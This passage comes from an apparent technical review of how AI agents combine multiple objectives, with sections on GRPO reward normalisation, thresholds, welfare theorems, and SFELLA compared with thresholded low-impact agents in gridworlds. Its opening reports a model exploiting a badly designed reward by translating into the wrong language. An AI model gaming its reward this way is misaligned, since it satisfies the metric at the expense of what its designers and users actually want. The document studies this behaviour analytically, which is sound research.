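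When translating into Chinese, the GRPO model produced 68.7% of its outputs in something other than Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. Adding a penalty for using the wrong language cut these figures to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the judge then rated the two methods almost equally. Much of MO-GRPO's advantage therefore came from withstanding a badly designed reward.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also normalise each reward separately in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, and then normalise the combined advantage across the whole batch. They argue that adding the rewards first discards information. Suppose a model writes two answers, each rewarded on two pass-or-fail tests, and the worse answer fails both. Plain GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the better one passes one test or both. GDPO doubles these advantages when the better answer passes both.

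They trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on mathematics with rewards for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the model reached 29.4% accuracy with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and it exceeded the length limit in 6.5% of answers with GDPO and 10.8% with GRPO. Before this training, the model scored 29.8% but exceeded the limit in 91.5% of its answers. The accuracy gap between the two methods was smaller on larger models, and GRPO was slightly ahead in some tests.

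*Two is better than one* (2026) likewise found that accuracy stayed at its peak when each reward was normalised separately, but gradually declined when the rewards were added together before being normalised.

However, a shared scale does not make the weights express priorities. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 with a 7B model, the share of AIME answers over the length limit moved by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn. The standard deviation measures how much the current answers differ on a reward, not how hard the reward is to improve. A cap on a normalised weight could therefore have as little effect as the cap of 0.6 did in the ten-hour example.

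Equal influence can also be the wrong aim. Ichihara and colleagues concede that it is a problem when objectives have unequal priorities, as safety and style do. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training runs, describes four attempts with variants of GDPO, none of which beat a simpler method that kept correctness dominant. It attributes the first failure to the use of five rewards, which diluted the signal from each. These logs are consistent with the concern about priorities, but they are weak evidence against separate normalisation in general, because one of the other runs crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory.

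Small spreads in reward cause a different problem. Suppose 15 of 16 answers get a reward of 1 and the last gets 0.999. Its normalised score is about −3.9, the same as if it had scored 0, so a difference that may be only noise counts as much as complete failure. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO, that under its assumptions the minimum variance of a prompt's training signal is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

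### What normalisation does to a threshold

Subtracting a group's average removes the information needed to apply a threshold. Suppose safety scores must be at least 5. One group of answers scores 2, 3 and 4, and another scores 7, 8 and 9. After normalisation, both groups' scores become −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Training then reinforces the unsafe answer that scored 4 and discourages the safe answer that scored 7. If every answer in a group scores 2, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes no safety signal.

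No threshold on the normalised scores can fix this, because the same value represents a different level of safety in each group. A fixed scale avoids the problem, because a threshold of 5 always converts to the same normalised number. Ichihara and colleagues also tried a version that estimated each reward's average and standard deviation once, from older translation data, and then kept them fixed. It prevented exploitation of the readability reward nearly as well as MO-GRPO. However, these statistics differ between kinds of text, which they found could make learning unstable.

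Normalisation also weakens the effect of diminishing returns. The logarithms of 101, 102 and 103 are much closer together than those of 1, 2 and 3, which is how the logarithm lowers the effective weight of a goal that is doing well. Normalising each set of logarithms separately gives about −1.3, 0.2 and 1.1 for the lower set and −1.2, 0 and 1.2 for the higher set. Dividing by the standard deviation spreads the higher set back out, so the goal that was already doing well regains its influence.

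A remedy is to apply the threshold before normalising. Liu and colleagues did this by giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct. With GDPO, the 7B model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight on length then had steadier effects.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) presents another Lagrangian method, which keeps the thresholds outside the normalisation. It adjusts each constraint's weight by comparing the raw share of answers that violate the constraint with a threshold such as 1%. It normalises only the signal that updates the model.

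They also show why adding the signals before normalising them is especially harmful here. Each constraint's effective weight is its intended weight multiplied by $\sigma_k/\sigma$, the constraint's standard deviation divided by that of the weighted sum. Raising one constraint's weight changes $\sigma$, and so changes the effective weights of all the others. In a driving simulation, the method that added first gave the rule about staying on the drivable area almost the largest possible weight, yet compliance on ordinary scenes was 88.7%. Normalising each signal separately gave 92.8%, but with less progress along the route. Both methods missed the 99% target.

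On grade-school mathematics problems, Girgis and colleagues treated correctness as a constraint and short answers as the main reward. Their 7B model solved 88.7% of the problems, compared with 76.8% for GDPO, but its answers were about twice as long. PPO-Lagrangian, an older constrained method that trains a second network to predict rewards, reached 89.1%. These results support an explicit threshold on the most important goal more than they support Girgis and colleagues' method of enforcing it.

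### A natural zero, a common unit or neither

The choice of rule depends on what the designer knows about the scores. If the scores share a unit, such as patients cured, a weighted sum has a clear meaning. A concave transform of each count also has a clear meaning if the designer wants to favour the smaller count.

When the goals have no common unit, the Nash product is a better choice, provided each goal has a natural zero. Zero parcels delivered is a natural zero, and so is the result of doing nothing, if the agent is meant to improve on that result. Zero degrees Celsius is not, since a room at 2 degrees is not twice as warm as one at 1 degree. Maximizing the product can mean giving up a great deal on other goals for a small gain in a goal that is near zero, so each zero should also be a level at which the designer would accept that trade.

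Maximin, soft-min and CVaR compare levels across goals, so they depend on both the unit and the zero point of each goal's scale. For each goal, people could fix both on a straight-line scale by naming one level that is barely acceptable and another that is fully adequate. Recording those levels in the goal's own terms, such as battery charge or distance in metres, would let an auditor notice when someone changes the scale.

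When people cannot agree on units or zero points, thresholds require the least agreement. Each protected goal needs only one level, set in its own unit, and no comparison with the other goals. Scoring goals as pass or fail, as Girgis and colleagues do, also gives them a common unit, the percentage of cases that fail. However, a narrow miss then counts the same as a disaster.

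## Should the rule apply to expected totals or to actual results?

A limit on the percentage of cases that fail is a limit on an average, so it allows some cases to go badly. Every aggregation rule raises the same issue when results are uncertain. In the ten-hour example, an hour of work always yielded the same score, but most agents can't be sure what their actions will produce. Such an agent can calculate each objective's expected score and then combine the expected scores, or it can combine the scores within each possible result and then take the expectation of the combined score.

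Suppose policy P scores either (10, 0) or (0, 10), depending on a fair coin toss, while policy Q always scores (4, 4). If maximin applies to expected scores, it selects P, because P's expected scores are (5, 5) and its minimum of 5 beats Q's 4. If maximin applies to actual results, it selects Q, because P always scores 0 on one objective while Q's minimum is 4. (These policies and the other figures for A and B are invented.)

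| Rule | Expected scores: P | Expected scores: Q | Actual results: P | Actual results: Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, weights of 1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Sum of shifted logarithms | 3.58 | 3.22 | 2.40 | 3.22 |
| Nash product | 25 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Maximin | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Soft-min, $b = 1$ | 5 | 4 | 0.69 | 4 |
| CVaR, tail fraction 0.6 | 5 | 4 | 1.67 | 4 |

All the soft rules in the table prefer P on expected scores and Q on actual results. The weighted sum gives the same figures both ways, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. For any concave rule $F$ and random scores $s$, Jensen's inequality states that

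$$\mathbb{E}[F(s)] \le F(\mathbb{E}[s]).$$

The expected scalarised return applies the rule to each actual result and then averages, while the scalarised expected return applies the rule to the expected score on each objective. A concave rule penalises imbalance between objectives, but averaging first can hide imbalance in the individual results.

When rules apply to actual results, two rules that agree whenever the result is certain can still disagree about gambles, as MORE and soft-min do. Suppose a policy has an equal chance of (1, 1) and (7, 7). On average, this gamble scores higher than Q on the product of the scores (25 against 16), the same on the square root of the product (4 against 4) and lower on the sum of logarithms (1.9 against 2.8). "Maximise the Nash product" is an incomplete instruction for an agent that faces chance, because it doesn't specify which of these three measures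 to average.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Under expected utility theory, an agent gives each possible result a number and ranks gambles by the expectation of that number. Any rule for combining objectives fits this theory when applied to actual results, but a curved rule applied to expected scores does not. For example, under maximin, (10, 0) and (0, 10) are each worth 0, but a coin toss between them is worth 5 because its expected scores are (5, 5). This violates the independence axiom, which implies that a gamble between two equally good results is as good as either.

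That looks like a strong argument for using actual results, but a theorem about groups of people complicates it. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered how to judge what is best for a society. Mongin (1994) states the result in two conditions. The individuals and the social planner all follow expected utility theory, and the planner is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. The planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant:

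$$u = \sum_i a_i u_i + b.$$

The coin example shows why. Let A and B take the place of two people, with their scores as utilities, and let $V$ be the planner's utility. P gives each of them an expected score of 5, the same as a certain (5, 5), so both are indifferent and the planner must be too. Expected utility theory also puts P's value halfway between the values of its two results. Together these give

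$$V(5, 5) = \tfrac{1}{2}V(10, 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}V(0, 10).$$

The same reasoning works for any two results and any odds, so $V$ must rise or fall at a constant rate along every straight line. Only a weighted sum plus a constant does that. Maximin fails the equation because it gives 5 on the left and 0 on the right.

A related condition, ex ante Pareto, requires the planner to prefer any gamble that everyone would rationally prefer. *The Equality Objection*, an article defending utilitarianism, uses this condition to argue against rules that favour equality. Abel and Beth can each have 45 units of well-being for certain, or a coin toss can give one of them 80 and the other 20. Each expects 50 from the toss, so both would choose it. A planner who insists on the safe option to avoid inequality overrules them both.

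### Diamond's objection

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, argued against the other condition, that the planner should follow expected utility theory. Suppose two patients have equal claims to the same kidney, and giving it to either is equally good. The theory's independence axiom then implies that a coin toss is no better than picking one of them. Many people think the toss is better, because it gives both patients a chance. On this view, the planner should care about how chances are shared as well as who gets the kidney, which supports applying a concave rule to expected scores.

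The standard difficulty is that if tossing a coin is better than giving the kidney to the first patient, the planner seems to have the same reason to toss again after the coin selects that patient. The natural answer is that the second patient has already had a fair chance. A planner who gives this answer must keep track of the chances that patients had and lost, much as Garrabrant's couple had to remember their old plan to stick to it.

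Diamond's point is persuasive when the objectives stand for people, such as two groups of passengers who share a taxi, but much weaker when they are a drone's battery and its distance from pedestrians. A patient who loses a fair lottery has at least been treated fairly, whereas a pedestrian gains nothing from the chance that the drone might have neglected its battery instead.

### Which soft rules are coherent

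Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with some soft rules, because its utilities need not be the raw scores. If the designer defines each objective's utility as the logarithm of its score, a sum of logarithms is a weighted sum of utilities. Whether such utilities measure anything morally important has long been disputed. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) report that Sen criticised Harsanyi's theorems in 1977 and 1986 as hardly relevant to social ethics. They defend the theorems' link to utilitarianism, but only on the assumption that a utilitarian ranking of riskless options extends to lotteries in a way that meets the theorem's conditions. By choosing the utility curve, the designer of an AI agent also chooses how much risk to accept on each objective.

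The same solution does not work for maximin. Compare P with a policy that has an equal chance of (10, 10) and (0, 0). Under both policies, A and B each have a 50% chance of 10 and a 50% chance of 0, so no choice of utilities for the separate objectives could distinguish the two policies. Yet maximin on actual results gives P an expected score of 0 and the other policy 5, because the score depends on whether the objectives fail together.

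| Rule | Follows expected utility theory | Indifferent if every objective has the same expected score | Indifferent if every objective faces the same odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Curved rule on expected scores | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of concave transforms on actual results | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximin, soft-min, CVaR or the plain product on actual results | Yes | No | No |

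Plain logarithms are a partial exception because they give a score of zero an infinitely bad value, which standard expected utility theory does not allow.

A "No" in the last column can be sensible. Suppose a drone needs both a charged battery and a clear path, and has each on half its flights. Half the flights succeed if the two always fail together, but none succeed if exactly one fails on each flight. A designer with objectives like these has good reason to reject Harsanyi's Pareto condition.

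The theorem also depends on shared probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that society can respect unanimous preferences both before and after the facts are known if it faces risk, but not under uncertainty in general, where people may disagree about the odds. Suppose A's forecaster is 90% sure the coin will favour A, and B's forecaster is 90% sure it will favour B. Each expects a score of 9, so both prefer P to a guaranteed (8, 8). But P yields 10 points in total whichever way the coin lands, while (8, 8) yields 16. Agreement between modules that use different forecasts is therefore weak evidence that a gamble is good.

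### What a single reward can express

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current situation and action, as rewards in reinforcement learning usually do. Skalse and Abate found that no Markovian reward can generally rank policies as maximin does. This is one case of a broader theorem that a single Markovian reward can reproduce a rule's ranking of policies by expected totals only if some weighted sum of the original rewards gives the same ranking.

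Apart from degenerate cases, this also excludes giving one objective strict priority over another, counting how many objectives reach their thresholds, and maximising one objective once another has reached its threshold. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to Harsanyi's, though theirs covers only the gambles that policies can produce in a given environment. They also show that a Markovian reward cannot express a curved function of a run's total reward, even when there is only one objective. Such a function could describe risk aversion, as in an agent that prefers a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing.

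The result depends on a strict definition of "express", under which the reward must rank all policies correctly, including poor ones. If the designer only wants one policy to be optimal, a suitable reward exists as long as that policy always takes the same action in the same situation. That is why Neufeld and colleagues could find penalties whose optimal policies respected a ranking of norms. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter test because learning rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that the agent might learn.

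### Remembering what has accumulated

An agent that applies the rule to actual results needs to know how the current run has gone so far, because the best action can depend on it even when the situation and options are the same. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, illustrate this with an agent that maximises the product of two totals and can add either (1, 1) or (10, 0) to them. If both totals are zero, (1, 1) is better because it gives a product of 1 instead of 0. If the agent has already collected (0, 10), then (10, 0) is better because it gives a product of 100 instead of 11.

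The usual solution is to include the accumulated totals in the agent's description of its situation. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, then pay the agent at each step for the change in the combined score:

$$\tilde r_t = F(R_t + r_t) - F(R_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the total before step $t$ and $r_t$ is the new reward. If $F(0) = 0$, these payments add up to $F$ of the final total. With the shifted logarithm, the first point of B pays 0.69 and the tenth pays 0.10. An ordinary learning method can now maximise the expected sum of the payments, because each depends only on the enlarged description and the action.

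The enlarged description can be very large. Peng and colleagues control its size by rounding each total down to a multiple of some step $\alpha$. With $d$ objectives and $T$ time steps, planning takes time proportional to

$$|S|^2\,|A|\,(T/\alpha)^d,$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. They prove that a small enough $\alpha$ brings the policy within any chosen distance of the best one, provided the rule is smooth enough that small changes in the totals cause only small changes in the combined score. The time no longer grows exponentially with the length of the run, as it would if the planner examined every possible history, but it still grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With 100 time steps and $\alpha = 1$, the last factor is 10,000 for two objectives and 10 billion for five.

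They tested the planner on a simulated taxi with several queues of passengers, where each queue is one objective. The table compares the planner's average combined score over ten random starts with the best result from four simpler methods.

| Queues | Geometric mean: planner | Geometric mean: best alternative | Minimum: planner | Minimum: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 6.41 | 3.00 | 4.07 |
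| 3 | 5.00 | 3.46 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.60 | 1.70 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 1.70 | 0.00 |

An agent that maximised the equally weighted sum scored 0 in every row on both measures. The planner's advantage was clearest with four or five queues. With two queues, its minimum score was lower than that of a method that alternated between the best policy for each queue. An optimal planner would have scored at least as high, so the proof's accuracy guarantee evidently did not hold here, where $\alpha$ was 1, coarser than the proof requires. The taxi's world was also deterministic, so the test is more informative about the value of memory than about handling chance.

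### Estimating effective weights from samples

An agent that combines expected totals doesn't need to remember the current run, but to improve its policy it needs each objective's effective weight at the true expected totals, which it can only estimate by sampling. Suppose the rule is a sum of logarithms and A's expected total is 5, so its effective weight is 1/5, or 0.2. If the agent's estimate of the total is equally likely to be 4 or 6, the effective weight it calculates will average 0.208. The weight is too high on average, even though the estimate of the total is right on average, because $1/x$ is curved.

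*Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) shows how this error increases the number of samples needed. Under basic smoothness assumptions, the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs in a batch, so existing policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps, need a large batch at every step. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best combined score, these methods need samples proportional to $\varepsilon^{-4}$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for ordinary reinforcement learning. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 100 million samples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

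Their method reaches the standard rate by choosing the batch size at random. It draws a whole number $q$ with probability $2^{-q}$, samples $2^q$ runs, and compares the effective weights calculated from the whole batch with those from its first half. It multiplies the difference by $2^q$ and adds it to an estimate based on a single run. On average, the result equals the estimate from the largest permitted batch, although most batches are small. Rules with an extra degree of smoothness don't need random batch sizes, because the error shrinks in proportion to the batch size and a simple average reaches the same rate.

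The power family qualifies if every expected total stays above some positive level. Soft-min also qualifies, though the guarantee would be weak for a large $b$. Plain maximin does not qualify, because its effective weights change abruptly.

*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) reports the same two rates for a related problem, in which an agent maximises concave functions of how often it visits each state and takes each action. The agent needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ runs if it collects fresh data for each policy, and $\varepsilon^{-2}$ if it reuses old data, up to an error that depends on the class of policies. The paper's utilities are sums of separate terms for each time step, so the result generally doesn't cover a concave function of several objectives' totals over a whole run.

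### Both orders in one framework

Kim and colleagues combine the two orders in a single formula,

$$G\big(\mathbb{E}[F(R)]\big),$$

where $F$ applies to the totals $R$ of each run and $G$ applies to the resulting averages. If $G$ is a plain sum, the formula combines actual results. If $F$ leaves the totals unchanged, it combines expected ones. Their algorithm, AETDICE, learns from a fixed set of recorded runs by giving more weight to the recorded actions that the best policy would take more often.

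In one test, a taxi served two groups of passengers for 50 time steps. With a concave rule on actual results, it served both groups in every run. With the rule on expected totals, it served only the first group in some runs and only the second in others. Halfway through a run in which the taxi had already served the first group three times, the actual-results version switched to the second group, while the expected-totals version carried on as before. In a separate maze test, the expected-totals version achieved higher average scores but varied far more between runs. A designer can also set Kim and colleagues' formula between the two extremes to trade some average performance for steadier runs.

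The framework needs recorded runs that cover the accumulated totals as well as the ordinary states and actions, and such data is harder to obtain. Its algorithm, AETDICE, does not always achieve the best score on its own objective. On a simulated four-legged robot with a rule that rewarded specialising in one direction, AETDICE set for actual results scored 1,067. A simpler method that Kim and colleagues also developed scored 1,251, and a weighted sum with all its weight on one direction scored 1,221.

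Another experiment shows how easily the two orders can be confused. A walking robot that maximised distance relative to energy use tended to collapse, and adding a safety term prevented this. Kim and colleagues describe the term as a penalty on runs that come close to a safety threshold. But their formula takes the logarithm of the average safety margin, so many safe runs could mask a few very unsafe ones. To penalise each run, the formula would have to take the logarithm of each run's margin before averaging.

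### One deployment or many

Applying the rule to expected totals makes sense if a bad run for one objective can be made up in a later run. Suppose the agent repeats its policy and the scores add up across runs. Q is better for up to 15 runs. After 16 runs, Q has (64, 64), but the lower of P's two totals averages 64.3, because the coin tosses have begun to even out. From then on, P is better even under maximin on actual results, if "result" means the total over all the runs. A designer should therefore ask over what period a shortfall can be made up, and apply the rule to the totals for that period.

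Running many copies at once does not guarantee even totals. If 16 copies of P each toss their own coin, the totals will probably be fairly even. If one coin decides for all of them, the totals are (160, 0) or (0, 160). The expected totals are (80, 80) in both cases, so a rule applied only to expected totals rates a balanced fleet the same as one in which every copy abandons the same objective.

Some shortfalls can never be repaired. Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, gives the example of a clinical trial, where each patient receives treatment once and nobody can rerun the trial. Earlier work on such problems took the expected benefit for each patient and then the geometric mean over patients. Ghosh takes the geometric mean within each possible trial and then the expectation. Suppose a coin decides which of two patients gets a drug with a benefit of 0.9 and which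 gets one with a benefit of 0.1. The earlier measure gives 0.5, since each patient expects 0.5. Ghosh's gives $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3$, which reflects the fact that one patient always does badly. (The product here runs over patients, not over an agent's goals, but the question of order is the same.)

With $k$ treatments and $T$ patients, Ghosh proves that the average shortfall from the best treatment shrinks like $\sqrt{k/T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, which matches the rate for the earlier, more lenient measure. Every treatment must have a positive average benefit, because a single use of a worthless one makes the product zero. As written, the algorithm gives all the treatments in rotation until the most successful one has accumulated a benefit of $3{,}780 \ln T$. With ten treatments, this takes roughly half a million patients even if the best treatment always works, so the guarantee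 is of little practical use for an ordinary trial.

If a designer will deploy an agent only once, applying the rule to actual results protects a neglected goal, while applying it to expected totals protects that goal only on average. But the first method still averages over possible results. Suppose a policy has a 90% chance of scoring (10, 10) on goals A and B and a 10% chance of scoring (10, 0). Maximin on actual results gives it an average minimum of 9, so the agent prefers it to a certain (8, 8) and accepts a 10% risk that B gets nothing. A designer who finds that risk too high has to limit it separately, for example by averaging the minimum over only the worst 10% of results, where the risky policy scores 0 and the certain one scores 8.

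## Do smooth rules protect safety as well as thresholds do?

A designer who finds a 10% risk to a safety goal too high can rule it out with a threshold or penalize it heavily with a steep curve. Smith and colleagues ran the closest direct test of the two approaches in the study that introduced SFELLA, the curve with logarithmic gains and exponential losses, which appeared online in December 2022. They compared SFELLA with a thresholded agent in gridworlds small enough for the agents to store all their predictions in a table. The result is early, and nobody seems to have replicated it. Pihlakas has since helped build a set of benchmarks with homeostatic and open-ended goals, which would suit a replication.

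### Four small worlds and a hidden score

Vamplew, Foale, Dazeley and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, designed the thresholded agent to have a low impact, meaning that it should finish its task without disturbing its surroundings more than it must. The agent gets a task reward of 25 for each bottle it delivers, or 50 for reaching a goal, and loses 1 for each time step. A separate impact reward takes away 1 when the agent disturbs something and gives it back when the agent puts things right. There are four tasks:

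- In Breakable Bottles, the agent carries two bottles along a row of five squares. If it carries both at once, it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each square between the ends, and a dropped bottle breaks.
- Unbreakable Bottles is the same, except that the agent can pick up a bottle it has dropped.
- In Sokoban, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can quickly push it into a corner, where it stays for good, or take longer and push it somewhere it can be moved back from.
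- In Doors, the agent can reach the goal in 6 moves by leaving doors open behind it, in 8 by closing them, or in 10 by walking around.

A performance score hidden from the agents represents what the designer wants. It equals the task reward minus 50 for each bottle left on the ground, 25 for each wall the box touches at the end, or 10 for each door left open. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, point out that this score is an arbitrary weighted sum. It therefore measures one trade-off between speed and care, not safety alone.

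Each agent learns to predict the total task reward $Q_P$ and the total impact reward $Q_A$ that will follow each action. The thresholded agent picks the action with the highest $\min(Q_A, \tau)$, where $\tau$ is the threshold, and uses $Q_P$ only to break ties. The SFELLA agent applies its curve to both predictions and adds the results. Every agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then ran for another 100 with learning switched off. Smith and colleagues repeated each condition 100 times.

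### Scores during and after learning

The table gives the average hidden score. The equal-weight sum simply adds the two predictions.

| Task | During: equal-weight sum | During: SFELLA | During: thresholded | After: equal-weight sum | After: SFELLA | After: thresholded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 1.48 | 6.54 | 1.81 | 27.42 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Doors | −0.47 | 4.38 | 3.87 | 25.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
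| Unbreakable Bottles | 28.76 | 27.99 | 27.09 | 43.70 | 43.64 | 43.63 |
| Sokoban | −14.97 | −10.29 | 10.76 | −4.00 | 4.36 | 40.00 |

During learning, SFELLA beat the thresholded agent in three tasks, by 4.7 points in Breakable Bottles and by less than 1 point in each of the other two. It lost by 21 points in Sokoban, more than three times its combined lead in the other three tasks.

After learning, the two agents matched on everything except Sokoban, where SFELLA's average score of 4.36 combines two different outcomes. An agent scores 50 − 10 = 40 if it takes the slow route and 50 − 4 − 50 = −4 if it pushes the box into the corner. Taking the slow route in 19 repetitions and pushing the box into the corner in 81 would give an average of exactly 4.36.

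The arithmetic suggests that SFELLA gave the box enough weight. The fast route earns 46 in task reward and the slow one 40, a difference that SFELLA's curve reduces to only 0.14. The penalty for leaving the box out of place is 1.72, so an agent with accurate predictions would take the slow route.

The problem probably arises during learning. The slow route protects the box only if the agent also learns to put it back, and until then the route looks slower than the fast one and almost as harmful. Suppose the agent has put the box back one time in 20, so it predicts an impact of −0.95 instead of −1. On SFELLA's curve that improvement is worth 0.13, slightly less than the value lost to the extra time. A thresholded agent acts on any improvement in predicted impact below the threshold, so it takes the slow route and practises it. This fits Smith and colleagues' suggestion that Sokoban may reward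 getting safety right before pursuing the task.

The equal-weight sum left the doors open and pushed the box into the corner every time. With equal weights, the two extra steps needed to close both doors outweigh the one unit of impact that closing them restores. The sum did best in Unbreakable Bottles, where dropping a bottle only adds the time needed to pick it up.

ELA, whose curve has a ceiling, scored 5.28 during learning in Sokoban, far better than SFELLA. But it came last in Doors (−9.33) and Unbreakable Bottles (16.35). ELA's curve is nearly flat at a predicted task reward of 40, so wasting a few steps makes almost no difference.

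### Why the thresholded agent stalls

In some repetitions of Breakable Bottles, the thresholded agent's task score stopped improving around episode 2,000 and caught up with SFELLA's only around episode 4,000. Smith and colleagues attribute this to exploration, in which a learning agent tries random actions. Sometimes a random action leaves the agent holding two bottles. It can't put one down, and walking three squares with both gives it a 27% chance of dropping one. If the threshold rules out that much risk, it rules out every action that would finish the task, while standing still does no harm. The agent therefore waits, even though it loses a point of task reward at each step, because it uses task reward only to break ties.

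As exploration fades, the agent stops getting into this position. SFELLA never gets stuck there, because its penalty for a predicted impact of −0.27 is only 0.31. It accepts the risk and keeps moving.

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise reports that earlier thresholded methods lacked guarantees and could fail to reach the goal. Vamplew and colleagues found that noisy predictions also cause problems when they interact with nonlinear rules for choosing actions. Near a threshold, a small prediction error can make the rule forbid an acceptable action.

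These stalls are a form of decision paralysis, which can also affect SFELLA. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) argue in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* that strict maximin is more prone to it, and that an agent with dozens of objectives would usually choose to do nothing. If doing nothing scores zero on every objective, maximin rejects any action that lowers one of those scores, even slightly. SFELLA subtracts only 0.105 for a loss of 0.1, so a modest gain elsewhere can outweigh the loss.

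Smith and colleagues' remedy is to ask a person for guidance. This suits a household robot that can wait, but not a vehicle in traffic, where stopping is dangerous.

### What happens when the rewards change scale

Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment with one of the two rewards multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. They expected SFELLA to handle this rescaling better than the thresholded agent, especially when the impact reward changed. They claim "relative robustness improvements" in their abstract, but write in their discussion that the finding contradicted this hypothesis.

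During learning, SFELLA scored significantly higher in 16 of the 32 rescaled comparisons and significantly lower in 7. For the impact reward alone, the published table shows 6 wins and 2 losses, but the count in the text is 5 and 2. These counts are weak evidence of robustness because SFELLA was already ahead in three of the four tasks before any rescaling. The scores after learning are a better test. Each cell below gives SFELLA's score, followed by the thresholded agent's.

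| Reward rescaled | Task | × 0.01 | × 0.1 | × 10 | × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Breakable Bottles | 7.0 / 17.3 | 16.0 / 27.6 | 36 / 36 | 36 / 36 |
| Impact | Doors | 25 / 25 | 43 / 25 | 43 / 43 | 43 / 43 |
| Impact | Unbreakable Bottles | 43.7 / 43.7 | 43.7 / 43.7 | 43.6 / 43.1 | 39.4 / 37.8 |
| Impact | Sokoban | −4 / −4 | −4 / −4 | 40 / 40 | 40 / 40 |
| Task | Breakable Bottles | 36 / 36 | 36 / 36 | 36 / 36 | 36 / 36 |
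| Task | Doors | 43 / 43 | 43 / 43 | 43 / 43 | 43 / 43 |
| Task | Unbreakable Bottles | 43.6 / 43.6 | 43.6 / 43.6 | 43.6 / 43.6 | 33.2 / 43.7 |
| Task | Sokoban | 40 / 40 | 32.5 / 40 | 3.0 / 40 | 3.0 / 40 |

The results for the task reward support the paper's discussion and contradict its abstract. Rescaling the task reward made no real difference to the thresholded agent, which uses it only to break ties. In Sokoban, the number of repetitions in which SFELLA acted carefully ranged from all 100 when the task reward was multiplied by 0.01 to 16 of 100 when it was multiplied by 10 or 100.

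Neither rule is clearly more robust to rescaling the impact reward. Shrinking that reward made both agents fail in Sokoban and Breakable Bottles. A threshold set for violations that count as 1 lets through violations that count as 0.1, because thresholds generally depend on units. SFELLA held up better in Doors when the reward was scaled by 0.1, and the thresholded agent lost less in Breakable Bottles.

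### A plain sum with the right weights

The rescaled runs also test ordinary weights, because multiplying the impact reward by 100 in a plain sum is the same as giving it 100 times the weight. With that weight, the plain sum scored 36.00, 43.00, 43.62 and 40.00 after learning (in the order of the tasks above), practically the same as the original thresholded agent's scores. During learning it scored 6.05, 3.95, 27.42 and 10.86, which is slightly better than that agent on Doors, Unbreakable Bottles and Sokoban, and much better on Breakable Bottles. A weight of 10 was enough for Doors but not for Sokoban.

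SFELLA improved in the same way. When the impact reward was multiplied by ten, it matched the thresholded agent's original results after learning to within a tenth of a point in all four tasks. So the original comparison partly reflected tuning. The thresholded agent's threshold was tuned to these tasks, while SFELLA was designed for scores mostly between −3 and 3 and was applied without adjustment to task rewards of 40 or more.

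The 100 to 1 ratio that worked gives the impact reward 99% of the total weight, so a cap of 0.6 on any one weight would rule it out. The highest ratio allowed would be 1.5 to 1, and the agent would still leave the doors open, because two saved steps at a weight of 0.4 outweigh one unit of impact at 0.6. A cap of 0.01 on the task's weight alone would allow the 100 to 1 ratio. Large weights are enough here because the task reward never exceeds 50, and Nayebi's weight gaps also rely on this kind of ceiling.

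### Does smoothness explain the faster learning?

Smith and colleagues suspected that SFELLA learned faster because its curve responds to every change in a prediction, whereas a threshold ignores many of them. To test this, they rounded one of the two predictions before applying the curve, using step sizes including 0.01, 1 and 100. In Breakable Bottles, rounding the impact prediction to these three step sizes gave SFELLA scores of 6.61, 4.08 and 1.39, respectively. Rounding the task prediction gave 6.47, 6.37 and −40.38.

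They take this as support for smoothness, but the largest steps test whether the agent can detect reward or damage at all. At a step of 100, predictions below 50 all round to zero, so the agent can't tell whether finishing the task is worthwhile. Rounding impact that coarsely hides all the damage, and SFELLA's score falls to roughly that of the equal-weight sum.

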